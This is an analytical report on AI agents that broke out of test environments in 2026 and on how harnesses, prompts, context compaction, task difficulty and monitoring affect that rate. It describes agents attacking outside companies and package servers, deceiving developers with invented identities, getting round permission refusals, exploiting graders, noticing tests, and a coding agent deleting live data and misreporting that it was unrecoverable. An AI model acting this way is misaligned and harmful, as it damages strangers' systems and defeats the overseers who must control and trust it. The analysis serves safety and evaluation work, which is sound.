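Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages automatically. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the agent was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

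To test whether the model could have recognised the situation, Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, about 1% of the model's steps had clearly stated this. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero, although the evidence for a real internet had grown.

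Mythos 5 did change its behavior when Anthropic edited the latest output to state outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet. The model never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. AISI's additions did not have this effect, though some also stated the facts plainly. They were part of a long summary of earlier work, while Anthropic's line was in the most recent output, so the warning's position may matter. But the two experiments used different incidents, and neither tested the effect of position directly.

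In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others.

These findings changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. On 30 July it had described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. Anthropic has not changed its view of the practical cause. It thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

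Meta later disclosed a similar mistake. According to Scientific American, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Kumari associates the incident with Meta's Muse Spark model. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, a wider category than break-ins during tests.

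### A coding agent that deleted live data

An agent in development can damage a production system without breaking into anything if development and production share data and credentials. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent ran commands against the application's live database and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives.

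At the time, applications on Replit used one database for both development and live operation, so the access the agent needed to build and test the application also let it delete real records. The main safeguard was an order to stop making changes, which the agent ignored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and the company began to separate development and production databases. The agent had told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

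This case happened in development rather than in a formal staging copy, but a staging environment that keeps a live database password has the same weakness. Posts by Lemkin and Masad make up most of the public record, which is much smaller than what OpenAI or Anthropic published about their incidents. AI Investigations, an online guide for investigating such events, notes that the field has no shared standard of evidence.

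### Who noticed, and how late

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test incidents had different causes but shared one failure, which was that "they weren't being monitored". This is slightly too strong for OpenAI and AISI, whose general security tools did raise alerts, but neither had a monitor that followed the evaluation itself and could stop an agent when it left the exercise. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety group Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice". The two views are compatible, since AISI could have kept its test realistic and monitored it more closely.

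In several cases, an outsider reacted before the organisation running the agent did. The organisations themselves reported most of the delays below. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

| Case | What gave the agent access | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Flaws in a package server | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring tool | About 2 days for Hugging Face to lock the agents out; 8 days until OpenAI's alert |
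| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internet access that AISI allowed on purpose | A GitHub user challenged the main attack; AISI's general monitoring flagged Tor traffic | About 3 days from the first unsanctioned action to AISI's alert |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Misconfigured partner environment | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the run in its July review | Under an hour for PyPI; up to about 3 months for Anthropic |
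| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and the research model | Misconfigured partner environment | Anthropic's July review | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Misconfigured partner environment | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Meta | Testing error | Not established | Not established |
| Replit | One database for development and live use | The customer | Not established |

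## How the harness and the task change compromise propensity

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tested how much the evaluation's lighter harness had contributed. It found that the production harness could cut break-ins by a factor of more than 100.

A reduction of that size would make the harness one of the strongest safety measures an evaluator can choose. But OpenAI gave few details of the test, so the best clues to the causes come from other experiments.

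### What the rate depends on

Compromise propensity is a conditional probability. It depends on the model (m), the harness (h), the set of tasks (T) and the token budget (b), which is the amount of text the model may produce in one run:

p(m, h, T, b) = P(the agent breaks into a system outside its task | m, h, T, b)

Two estimates of compromise propensity are comparable only if all four conditions match and both evaluators count the same thing. One evaluator may count every serious attempt and another only successful intrusions, which a good firewall reduces without changing the number of attempts.

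The mix of tasks can change the compromise rate substantially, even when the model and harness stay the same. Suppose an agent breaks out in 30% of runs on tasks it can't solve and in 1% of runs on tasks it can. The overall rate is about 7.4% if 22% of the tasks are unsolvable, and about 2.5% if 5% are unsolvable.

### OpenAI's comparison of harnesses

OpenAI's new evaluation measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The company compared a production harness and system prompt with the lighter, generic prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI gives the result twice in its technical report, naming a different product each time. It first writes that the propensity "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and prompt. It later describes "preliminary" experiments with Codex's, in which the propensity falls to less than one percent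 "relative to baseline".

The two passages agree on the size of the effect, since less than a hundredth of the baseline means a reduction of more than 100-fold. But one refers to ChatGPT and the other to Codex, which are different products with different tools. Either OpenAI tested both or one of the names is a mistake.

The second passage gives the production rate only relative to the rate with the light prompt, though it is easy to misread as a rate below 1% of runs. If agents broke out in 50% of runs with the light prompt, the production rate would be below 0.5%, and if they broke out in 5%, it would be below 0.05%. The technical report doesn't give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model. The word "can" leaves open whether 100-fold was the usual result or the best of several. The figure also supports OpenAI's case that the incident does not reflect its products,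 which is a reason to want the missing numbers before relying on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a figure that may be close to the baseline. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in services around the real target. These services are honeypots, and an agent that attacks one has left its task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypots 55.4% of the time. If the harness comparison used the same test, a 100-fold cut would leave about 0.55%, or one run in 180. The match is inferred only from the similar descriptions of the two tests, and an easier set of tasks would have given a lower baseline.

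The technical report also lacks an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time. A production harness differs from a research harness in its prompt, tools, permission checks, handling of long transcripts and often its token budget, and any of these could have caused the drop. AISI addressed the wider problem in an April 2026 post, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which covers methods for finding out when and why models act against their users' intentions.

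Independent studies confirm that the harness changes what agents do, but they measure task success rather than compromise propensity. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 656 tasks, such as issuing refunds and updating records. Each model ran once in a harness from its own product family and once in Inspect, a general testing framework. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 65.4% of cases correctly in Codex and 61.0% in Inspect, while GLM-5.2 did slightly better in Inspect. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of four harnesses and found that the harnesses ranked differently depending on the model and the benchmark.

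These differences are far smaller than 100-fold, and they provide little evidence about break-ins. A harness that helps an agent keep going through a hard task may raise its score and give it more time to look for a way out. The closest behavior to a compromise in these studies is acting too early. Lin and colleagues found that agents sometimes retrieved the relevant information and then acted even though nothing in it justified the action. An agent that attacks a real company because it can reach the company from its test network makes a similar mistake, with much worse results.

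### Limits stated in the prompt

Stated limits are the possible cause with the best evidence, because AISI changed the wording of a prompt and counted the attacks. After the summer's incidents, it built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult cyber challenge where earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate the results of every tool call, so the agent can't reach a real system.

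GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went after outside targets in some of these simulations. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects that were not part of the challenge, invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to gain their trust. According to OpenAI's system card, it did so in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the scope description did not mention the internet. The count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

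The change in wording reduced attacks 30-fold. Because the second group had only two attacks, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 7-fold to 120-fold, if the samples were independent. In the replays of Mythos 5, a direct order also stopped most attacks but not all of them.

To work, a limit probably has to name the route that the agent would otherwise take. In July, OpenAI's agents were told to attack their target through one specified vulnerability, but this apparently did not keep them away from the package server. In AISI's July test, as OpenAI describes it, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but set no limits on internet use.

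A third experiment used a confirmation policy, which tells an agent when it must pause and ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unapproved purchases.

| Model | All misaligned outcomes, no policy | All misaligned outcomes, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
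|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut the overall rate by more than half for the three GPT-5.6 models but barely changed it for Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. It worked best on purchases, for which it gives a clear rule. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The errors measured were ordinary office mistakes rather than break-ins, but the results suggest that a prompt's benefit varies with the model and with how precisely the prompt describes the harm. An evaluator could not assume that one model's production prompt would protect another equally well.

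### Tools and permission checks

The tools in a harness can raise or lower the rate of compromise. An agent has fewer means of attack without a shell, but broken tools give it more reason to look for other means. OpenAI found the second effect when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the incident. The models probed their environment most often where the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

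In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test copy of a social media site. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrative rights, and used them to change the time another way. With a working date field, the agent would have had no reason to look for a workaround, and this one wouldn't have been possible if the browser had run with ordinary rights. OpenAI doesn't list the tools that agents had on either side of its harness comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the tools contributed to the results.

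Permission checks reduce successful break-ins by blocking actions. They may also affect what the agent tries next, which OpenAI tested with runs that begin just after auto-review has refused a request. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command. In 0.3%, it exploited a weakness in how the check was set up. Astra did not try to get around the refusal in any run.

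The results were worse when the barrier came from the environment, such as an access error or a content restriction. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in this test were mostly low and the tasks differed from those in the first, so the two sets of figures aren't a controlled comparison. One plausible reason for the gap is that with auto-review the agent also gets an instruction to avoid similar actions, whereas with an access error it has to work out whether it has met a rule or a fault.

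OpenAI discusses auto-review separately and doesn't specify whether it was running in the production half of the harness comparison. If it was, blocked actions may account for some of the 100-fold reduction.

A product also has a user who can answer questions. In AISI's simulations, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised them as automated. Many evaluation harnesses send such messages to keep a run going. An agent that has asked for permission can take a standard "please continue" as consent, or at least use it as an excuse. Pausing the run when the agent asks for permission would be a small change to the harness, although it is unclear from AISI's figures how many attacks this would prevent.

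### Instructions lost when the context is compressed

A limit in the prompt can help only while it remains in the model's context. In long runs, the limit can disappear when the harness summarises the older part of the transcript, a step called context compression or compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a user's restrictions at this step.

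In one experiment, an agent was told to look through an email inbox and suggest messages to delete, but not to act until told to. When the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and the agent then received a short message telling it to continue. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. One summary had restated the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

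Repeating the restriction in the first message after the summary reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 suggest that the summary's new description of the job still had some effect on the agent's behaviour, even after the restriction was repeated. In a larger set of tests, the summarising models kept an average of only 17% of the inserted restrictions. They kept far more when transcripts were shorter, about 90% in one group of tests at 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also built a tool that stores restrictions separately and adds them back after each summary, and it kept over 90% of them.

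This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns another model's unwanted deletions rather than break-ins, and the restrictions were in a user's message. A harness that resends its system prompt with every request keeps the restrictions in that prompt however many times the context is summarized. A production harness that puts its restrictions there would therefore have an advantage over a test that states them once in the task description, and the advantage would grow with the length of the run. As far as the technical report shows, nobody has published a test of this for compromise propensity in OpenAI's harnesses.

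### Token budgets and reasoning effort

OpenAI reports that its ExploitGym agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work. It gave them a range of token allowances, some far above those in its public products. It also reports that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons.

A simple model shows how large this effect could become. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of starting a break-in for every 100,000 tokens it produces. The chance of at least one break-in is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in a run of one million tokens, and about 40% in a run of five million. The real increase may be steeper, because OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they turned to more forbidden methods as time went on.

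The evidence is observational. Joining the message board was different from breaking into a system, and OpenAI does not separate the effect of extra time from the other effects of higher reasoning effort. Still, shorter runs may explain part of the 100-fold drop if the production harness also used a product's smaller token allowance. Running both harnesses with the same allowance would settle this, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

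Evaluators can't simply give agents less time. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An agent would look safer in a short test partly because the test measured less of what it can do.

### Tasks that no model had solved

In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

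OpenAI had looked into this because ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible. It is safer to call them unsolved, because Astra captured the flag legitimately 1.3% of the time in the later honeypot test, which used a selection of the hardest tasks. An agent that fails for hours can't be sure whether a task is very hard or broken, and the persistence that lets it solve very hard tasks also keeps it searching on broken ones.

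The 93% figure describes discussion on the board, so it can't be converted into a rate of break-ins. Task difficulty is also hard to separate from running time, because agents stop early if they solve the task and otherwise keep going until they use up their allowance. OpenAI reports that participation in the board and in the attack on Hugging Face could rise with both difficulty and time. To separate the two, an evaluator would compare solved and unsolved tasks after the same number of tokens.

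Even so, the contrast between the two groups of tasks is large, and it fits other cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, and AISI's simulations start from a series of failed attempts. Evaluators could remove tasks that have no known solution, or give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck. Removing these tasks would make it harder to measure how an agent behaves when it is stuck, which a propensity test should do. It would be better to keep a few of them and run them in a separate environment with no shared services.

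### Probing that training had rewarded

Some of the models' habits also came from training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the hidden copy was stored, used the flaw to obtain the original program, and submitted an exact copy. The grader rewarded the answer, so training strengthened the behaviour that produced it. The agent that changed the time on its social media post also earned a reward.

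OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning and found that probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Cheating more broadly had also increased, mostly through looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training.

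Training rewards are a likely cause of the increase, since OpenAI found cases in which the grader rewarded the behaviour. A more capable model will also find more flaws to exploit, so some of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat. Training two copies of a model, one without the rewarded cases, would distinguish the two explanations. The problem extends beyond one company's training. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it ran.

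A prompt that forbids break-ins changes the conditions in which the model works, but it doesn't undo what the model learned in training. The tendency to break in could return in any harness that lacks the prompt or drops it from a summary.

### AISI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) concludes that Astra carries out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target installs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

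The system card, published on 3 September, has the lower count of 60 in 499. The two figures can't come from the same runs counted the same way, because 29.2% of 499 would be about 146. The simulations probably differed. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, and it may have changed the scenarios or tested another version of the model. A looser definition of an attack is unlikely to explain the gap, since the higher figure refers to completed attacks. The 29.2% figure is best for comparing Astra with Sol, and the card's counts are best for judging the effect of the prompt, but neither gives a general rate for Astra.

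The two models also rank in opposite order in the two tests. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol attacked 55.4% of the time and Astra not at all. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Training may explain part of this difference. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in Astra's training, though it says it did not build training tasks around honeypots to pass its honeypot test. The effect of these penalties may have carried over better to services inside an exercise than to strangers' code on the internet. Astra may also have detected that AISI's internet was fake.

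AISI itself raises the objection that these results are much weaker evidence about Astra's real-world behaviour if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning, and it sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. The large effect of the prompt doesn't settle whether Astra attacks only in simulations, because a model could obey a ban on internet access either out of respect for other people's systems or because it thinks it is playing a game and follows the rules.

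One reply to the objection is that models in earlier incidents wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them, so a model's statement that a system is simulated does not guarantee safety. Another is that when models recognise a test, low rates of misbehaviour are also less reassuring. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

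Part of the difference between harnesses may also come from agents recognizing that they are being tested. A generic prompt and a capture-the-flag task make it obvious that the agent is in an exercise, while a product's system prompt suggests a real customer with real systems. Some test prompts are explicit, as when Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation. An agent that takes more liberties in exercises would behave better in the production harness even if that harness's instructions added no new limits. OpenAI's published comparison doesn't test this explanation.

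The best data on whether suspicion of a test explains Astra's better behaviour come from a different experiment, in which OpenAI used Sol and Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of its replays and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate in this experiment, though this method misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

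It is difficult to keep a model from noticing that it is in a test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

### From a rate to a number of break-ins

A low compromise rate can still produce incidents when the number of runs is large. Suppose 10% of runs in a bare harness end in a compromise. In 1,200 runs, roughly the number of agents on the July message board, an evaluator should expect 120 compromises. If a production harness cuts the rate 100-fold, to 0.1%, the expected number falls to 1.2. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is then 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

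| Compromise propensity per run | Expected compromises in 1,200 runs | Chance of at least one | Clean runs needed to rule out a rate this high (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 12 | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 70% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | 11% | About 30,000 |

The last column shows why the missing sample size in OpenAI's comparison matters. An evaluator who sees no compromise in 300 runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. The true rate could be 0.1% or 0.9%, and at 0.9% we would expect about 11 compromises in the next 1,200 runs. Showing a 100-fold reduction from a baseline of 10% would take about 3,000 runs without a compromise. From a baseline of 55.4%, it would take about 540, so a comparison on very hard tasks needs far fewer runs.

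OpenAI's replay of employee tasks is a real example of small rates at scale, although it counts a broader range of serious misbehaviour than break-ins. Sol and Astra worked on everyday tasks in the production Codex harness, and the monitor flagged 0.135% of Sol's tasks (73 cases) and 0.063% of Astra's (34 cases). In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages as that service.

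The calculation assumes that runs don't affect each other. That assumption failed in July because agents shared what they had found. If the first agent to break out can bring in a hundred others, a 70% chance of one compromise becomes a 70% chance of about a hundred compromises. A rate measured on agents that run alone will therefore be too low for agents that share a server.

How readily agents make contact also depends on the model. In a sample of Sol's runs in the honeypot test, 43% contained speculation about other agents and whether it could reach them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task with no internet connection and a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed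 them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages are higher than an ordinary task would produce.

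## Why test environments are often monitored last

Even a low rate of break-ins leaves a few bad runs among thousands, and someone has to notice them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had monitoring before the summer of 2026, but little of it covered agents during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on their products and on the coding agents their employees used. AISI, which has no product, relied on general security tools and on reading transcripts afterwards.

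### The order at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI

According to its technical report, OpenAI had long monitored its models' reasoning, but mainly where employees used frontier models for coding. It gave less attention to research workloads, which include training and evaluation. After the July incident, OpenAI extended these monitors to reinforcement learning and to evaluations of its frontier models. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

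An outside assessment shows the same gap. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as one reassuring sign. That evening, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day's alert came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected a port sweep. METR's praise may have been fair, but it concerned a different part of the company. METR wrote the post under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve it before publication, though METR understood this as a check for confidential information.

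METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was also about agents that developers use internally. The companies gave METR non-public information about how they monitored that use.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, partly because employees' use of agents had outgrown the existing monitoring. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company described its monitoring of internal coding agents the same month. In August it wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". All four of its known incidents happened in third-party evaluations.

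AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents practise attacks. By July it also had an automated monitor, described in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that searched transcripts for cheating. But it had not built a monitor that could flag or block an agent's actions while a cyber range was running.

These are only three organisations, and each published its account after something had gone wrong. A developer that had monitored its tests well from the start would have had less reason to publish. How common this order is elsewhere is unknown.

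### Documented and inferred explanations

AISI itself documents one cause: it had accepted open internet access with earlier models in mind. This can happen to careful teams. Whether internet access is safe depends on what the model will do with it, but teams store the decision as an environment setting, which stays in place when a more capable model arrives. OpenAI gives a milder version of the same explanation, writing that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

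Trust in the sandbox is also documented, most clearly at Anthropic, which relied largely on the environment's configuration and later listed real-time monitoring among the layers it had lacked. A team that believes a sandbox is sealed sees little reason to monitor it, and without monitoring, the team is unlikely to learn if that belief is wrong. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI recognised poor visibility into a model's network actions as a risk when it designed its controls, but it did not foresee that agents would use the package server to get out. AISI's network was open, so it trusted the models' safety training instead.

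Test environments may be monitored last because they have no customers. This explanation is plausible, since a contained test has no customers to complain when something fails, but it is inferred. OpenAI stresses that the incident had no effect on customer data or on its products, but doesn't offer this as a reason for where it had put its monitors. The absence of customers also stops being a good reason once an agent can reach the internet, because the people at risk are then strangers who never agreed to take part.

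Another inferred explanation is that runs are too numerous and too short to follow one by one. Anthropic notes that evaluators run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. In spring 2026 it was also producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. These reviews concerned the quality of training tasks, but they show how quickly human reviewers can become overloaded. None of the three organisations has cited the number of runs as its reason for not monitoring them live.

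Large numbers do make sampling attractive, and Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling finds common faults but easily misses rare ones. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs. If a reviewer had read a random 5% of all transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. (Anthropic does not give its actual sample size.)

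Anthropic's seven runs each took about 10 hours or more, and AISI's main run took 34 hours, so the incidents do not fit the claim that runs are short. They are little guide to the length of an ordinary test, because long runs give an agent more time to go wrong. But these runs were long enough that a live alert could have reached someone in time.

OpenAI's account describes divided ownership as a problem for the response. The company writes that its agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can require alignment, safety, security and post-training specialists. It is now specifying which teams must take part in a response and who may pause the work. OpenAI doesn't say this, but the same division may also explain the missing monitors, because each team may have assumed that watching evaluations was another team's job.

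In Anthropic's case, the work was split between Anthropic, which supplied the model, and an outside partner, which built the environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run continuous monitoring. That suggests its earlier arrangements either did not require this monitoring or did not enforce the requirement.

Computing cost is the least supported explanation, since none of the three organisations mentions it as a reason. It is still somewhat plausible, because live monitoring can require far more computation than reviewing a finished transcript. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes a million tokens. A live monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every step processes about 500 million, unless it stores earlier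 results or reads only the latest steps.

A cheap first filter removes most of this cost. In Anthropic's search of 481 million old transcripts, the first scan left only 1.9% for Claude to read. OpenAI also reviewed millions of old runs after its incident. Both companies could afford large-scale monitoring once they had a reason for it, so cost seems to be less of an obstacle than low priority.

### Companies that build agents on bought models

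The accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI contain little evidence about companies that buy access to a model and build their own agent. Such a company could plausibly monitor its test environment first. Its engineers would trace every step of the agent during development to find out why it fails, and might connect the live product to the same tools only after launch.

The claim that test environments are often monitored last is an inference about how software teams work, and it combines two kinds of monitoring that teams may set up in different orders. Tracing records what an agent did, while alerting calls a person when something looks wrong. A team might trace its agent in development long before it does so in production, but set up its first alerts in production, where someone is on call.

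A survey could test the claim by asking when each kind of monitoring was introduced in each environment. Surveys by companies that sell tracing software would need particular care because their respondents may already be customers or be interested in buying. The Replit case is weak evidence for or against the claim because development and live operation shared one database, so an accurate trace of the development agent would also have recorded the deletion of live data.

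### Whether monitoring changes what a test measures

The most serious argument against monitoring a test is that the monitor may alter the result. A monitor that blocks actions can do this, as can the misuse classifiers that evaluators switch off.

A monitor that can block actions is more likely to stop a long run by mistake than a short one. Suppose it checks every action and wrongly stops one harmless action in 10,000. A run of 50 actions then has a 0.5% chance of a mistaken stop, and a run of 3,000 has a 26% chance. Hard tasks usually take more actions, so the monitor would lower scores most on the tasks that evaluators use to find the limit of the model's ability.

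Detection-only mode avoids these problems as long as the agent can't perceive the monitor. The monitor should work outside the sandbox on copies of the transcript and network logs, so that the agent finds no unfamiliar file or process, and it shouldn't noticeably delay tool calls. If the environment is also used for training, the monitor's scores should stay out of the reward. Evaluators should wait until the test is over to repair a task in response to an alert, because otherwise later runs take place under different conditions from earlier ones.

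An agent may think it is being watched even when a test has no monitor. OpenAI's agents put days of work into trying to deceive an automated scorer that their test did not include. An unmonitored test may therefore already contain some of the distortion that the objection attributes to monitors.

An agent's beliefs about who is observing it can affect its behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. That result concerns answers to questions and doesn't show that the model attacks more often when it believes it is unobserved. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) gave seven models a quiz 25 times each and counted attempts to change the quiz program, get around its security or restart the quiz after a wrong answer. As the title indicates, models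 can misbehave despite a ban and surveillance. But 25 runs are too few to reveal small effects, because a model that never cheats in them could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 11%.

An evaluator can test the objection by giving the same tasks to the same model with and without the monitor. If the model solves about 60% of tasks, the evaluator needs roughly 1,500 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 380 runs per group. A developer that runs its cyber evaluations thousands of times can do enough runs for this test.

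The companies could have tried detection-only mode with tools they already had. After its incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth. Both companies chose runs they knew to be bad, so these tests don't show how many harmless runs the tools would have flagged.

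Detection-only mode is not enough when an agent can reach real systems, because an alert alone doesn't stop an attack. A sensible arrangement is to log everything inside the exercise and block only at its boundary. Blocking there does little to reduce the validity of a test like ExploitGym, where the task is to exploit one specified vulnerability. An agent that attacks a package server is no longer doing that task, so its success there wouldn't measure the intended skill. Blocking would interfere with a test of how far an unrestricted attacker could get, so an evaluator running one would need a simulated internet.

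### How to score a run that a monitor stopped

METR's standard method marks cheating attempts as failures, which is a precedent for scoring runs that a monitor stops. The rule works well when an agent finishes a task by cheating, because the agent has not shown the skill the task measures. The right score for a stopped run is less clear, since the agent might have returned to the task and solved it properly.

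Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs. The agent solves the task within scope in 40 and fails in 45, and a monitor stops the other 15.

| Treatment of the 15 stopped runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 of 85 | 47% |
| Count them as successes | 55 of 100 | 55% |

Leaving out the stopped runs is neutral only if the agent would have solved the task in them as often as in the others. That is unlikely if agents leave the exercise mostly when they are stuck. It is better to report stopped runs separately, with a capability score of between 40% and 55%. The upper end is the safer figure when the score helps decide how strong a model's safeguards should be.

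Reading the 15 transcripts would narrow the range. If five of the stops were false alarms, the evaluator could repeat those runs. If the agent then solved the task in three and failed in two, the range would be 43% to 53%, with ten stopped runs left. Those ten should also count when measuring propensity, as attempts to leave the exercise in 10% of runs. The evaluator should record attempts here because the monitor prevented some of them from becoming break-ins.

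### How undetected cheating distorts scores

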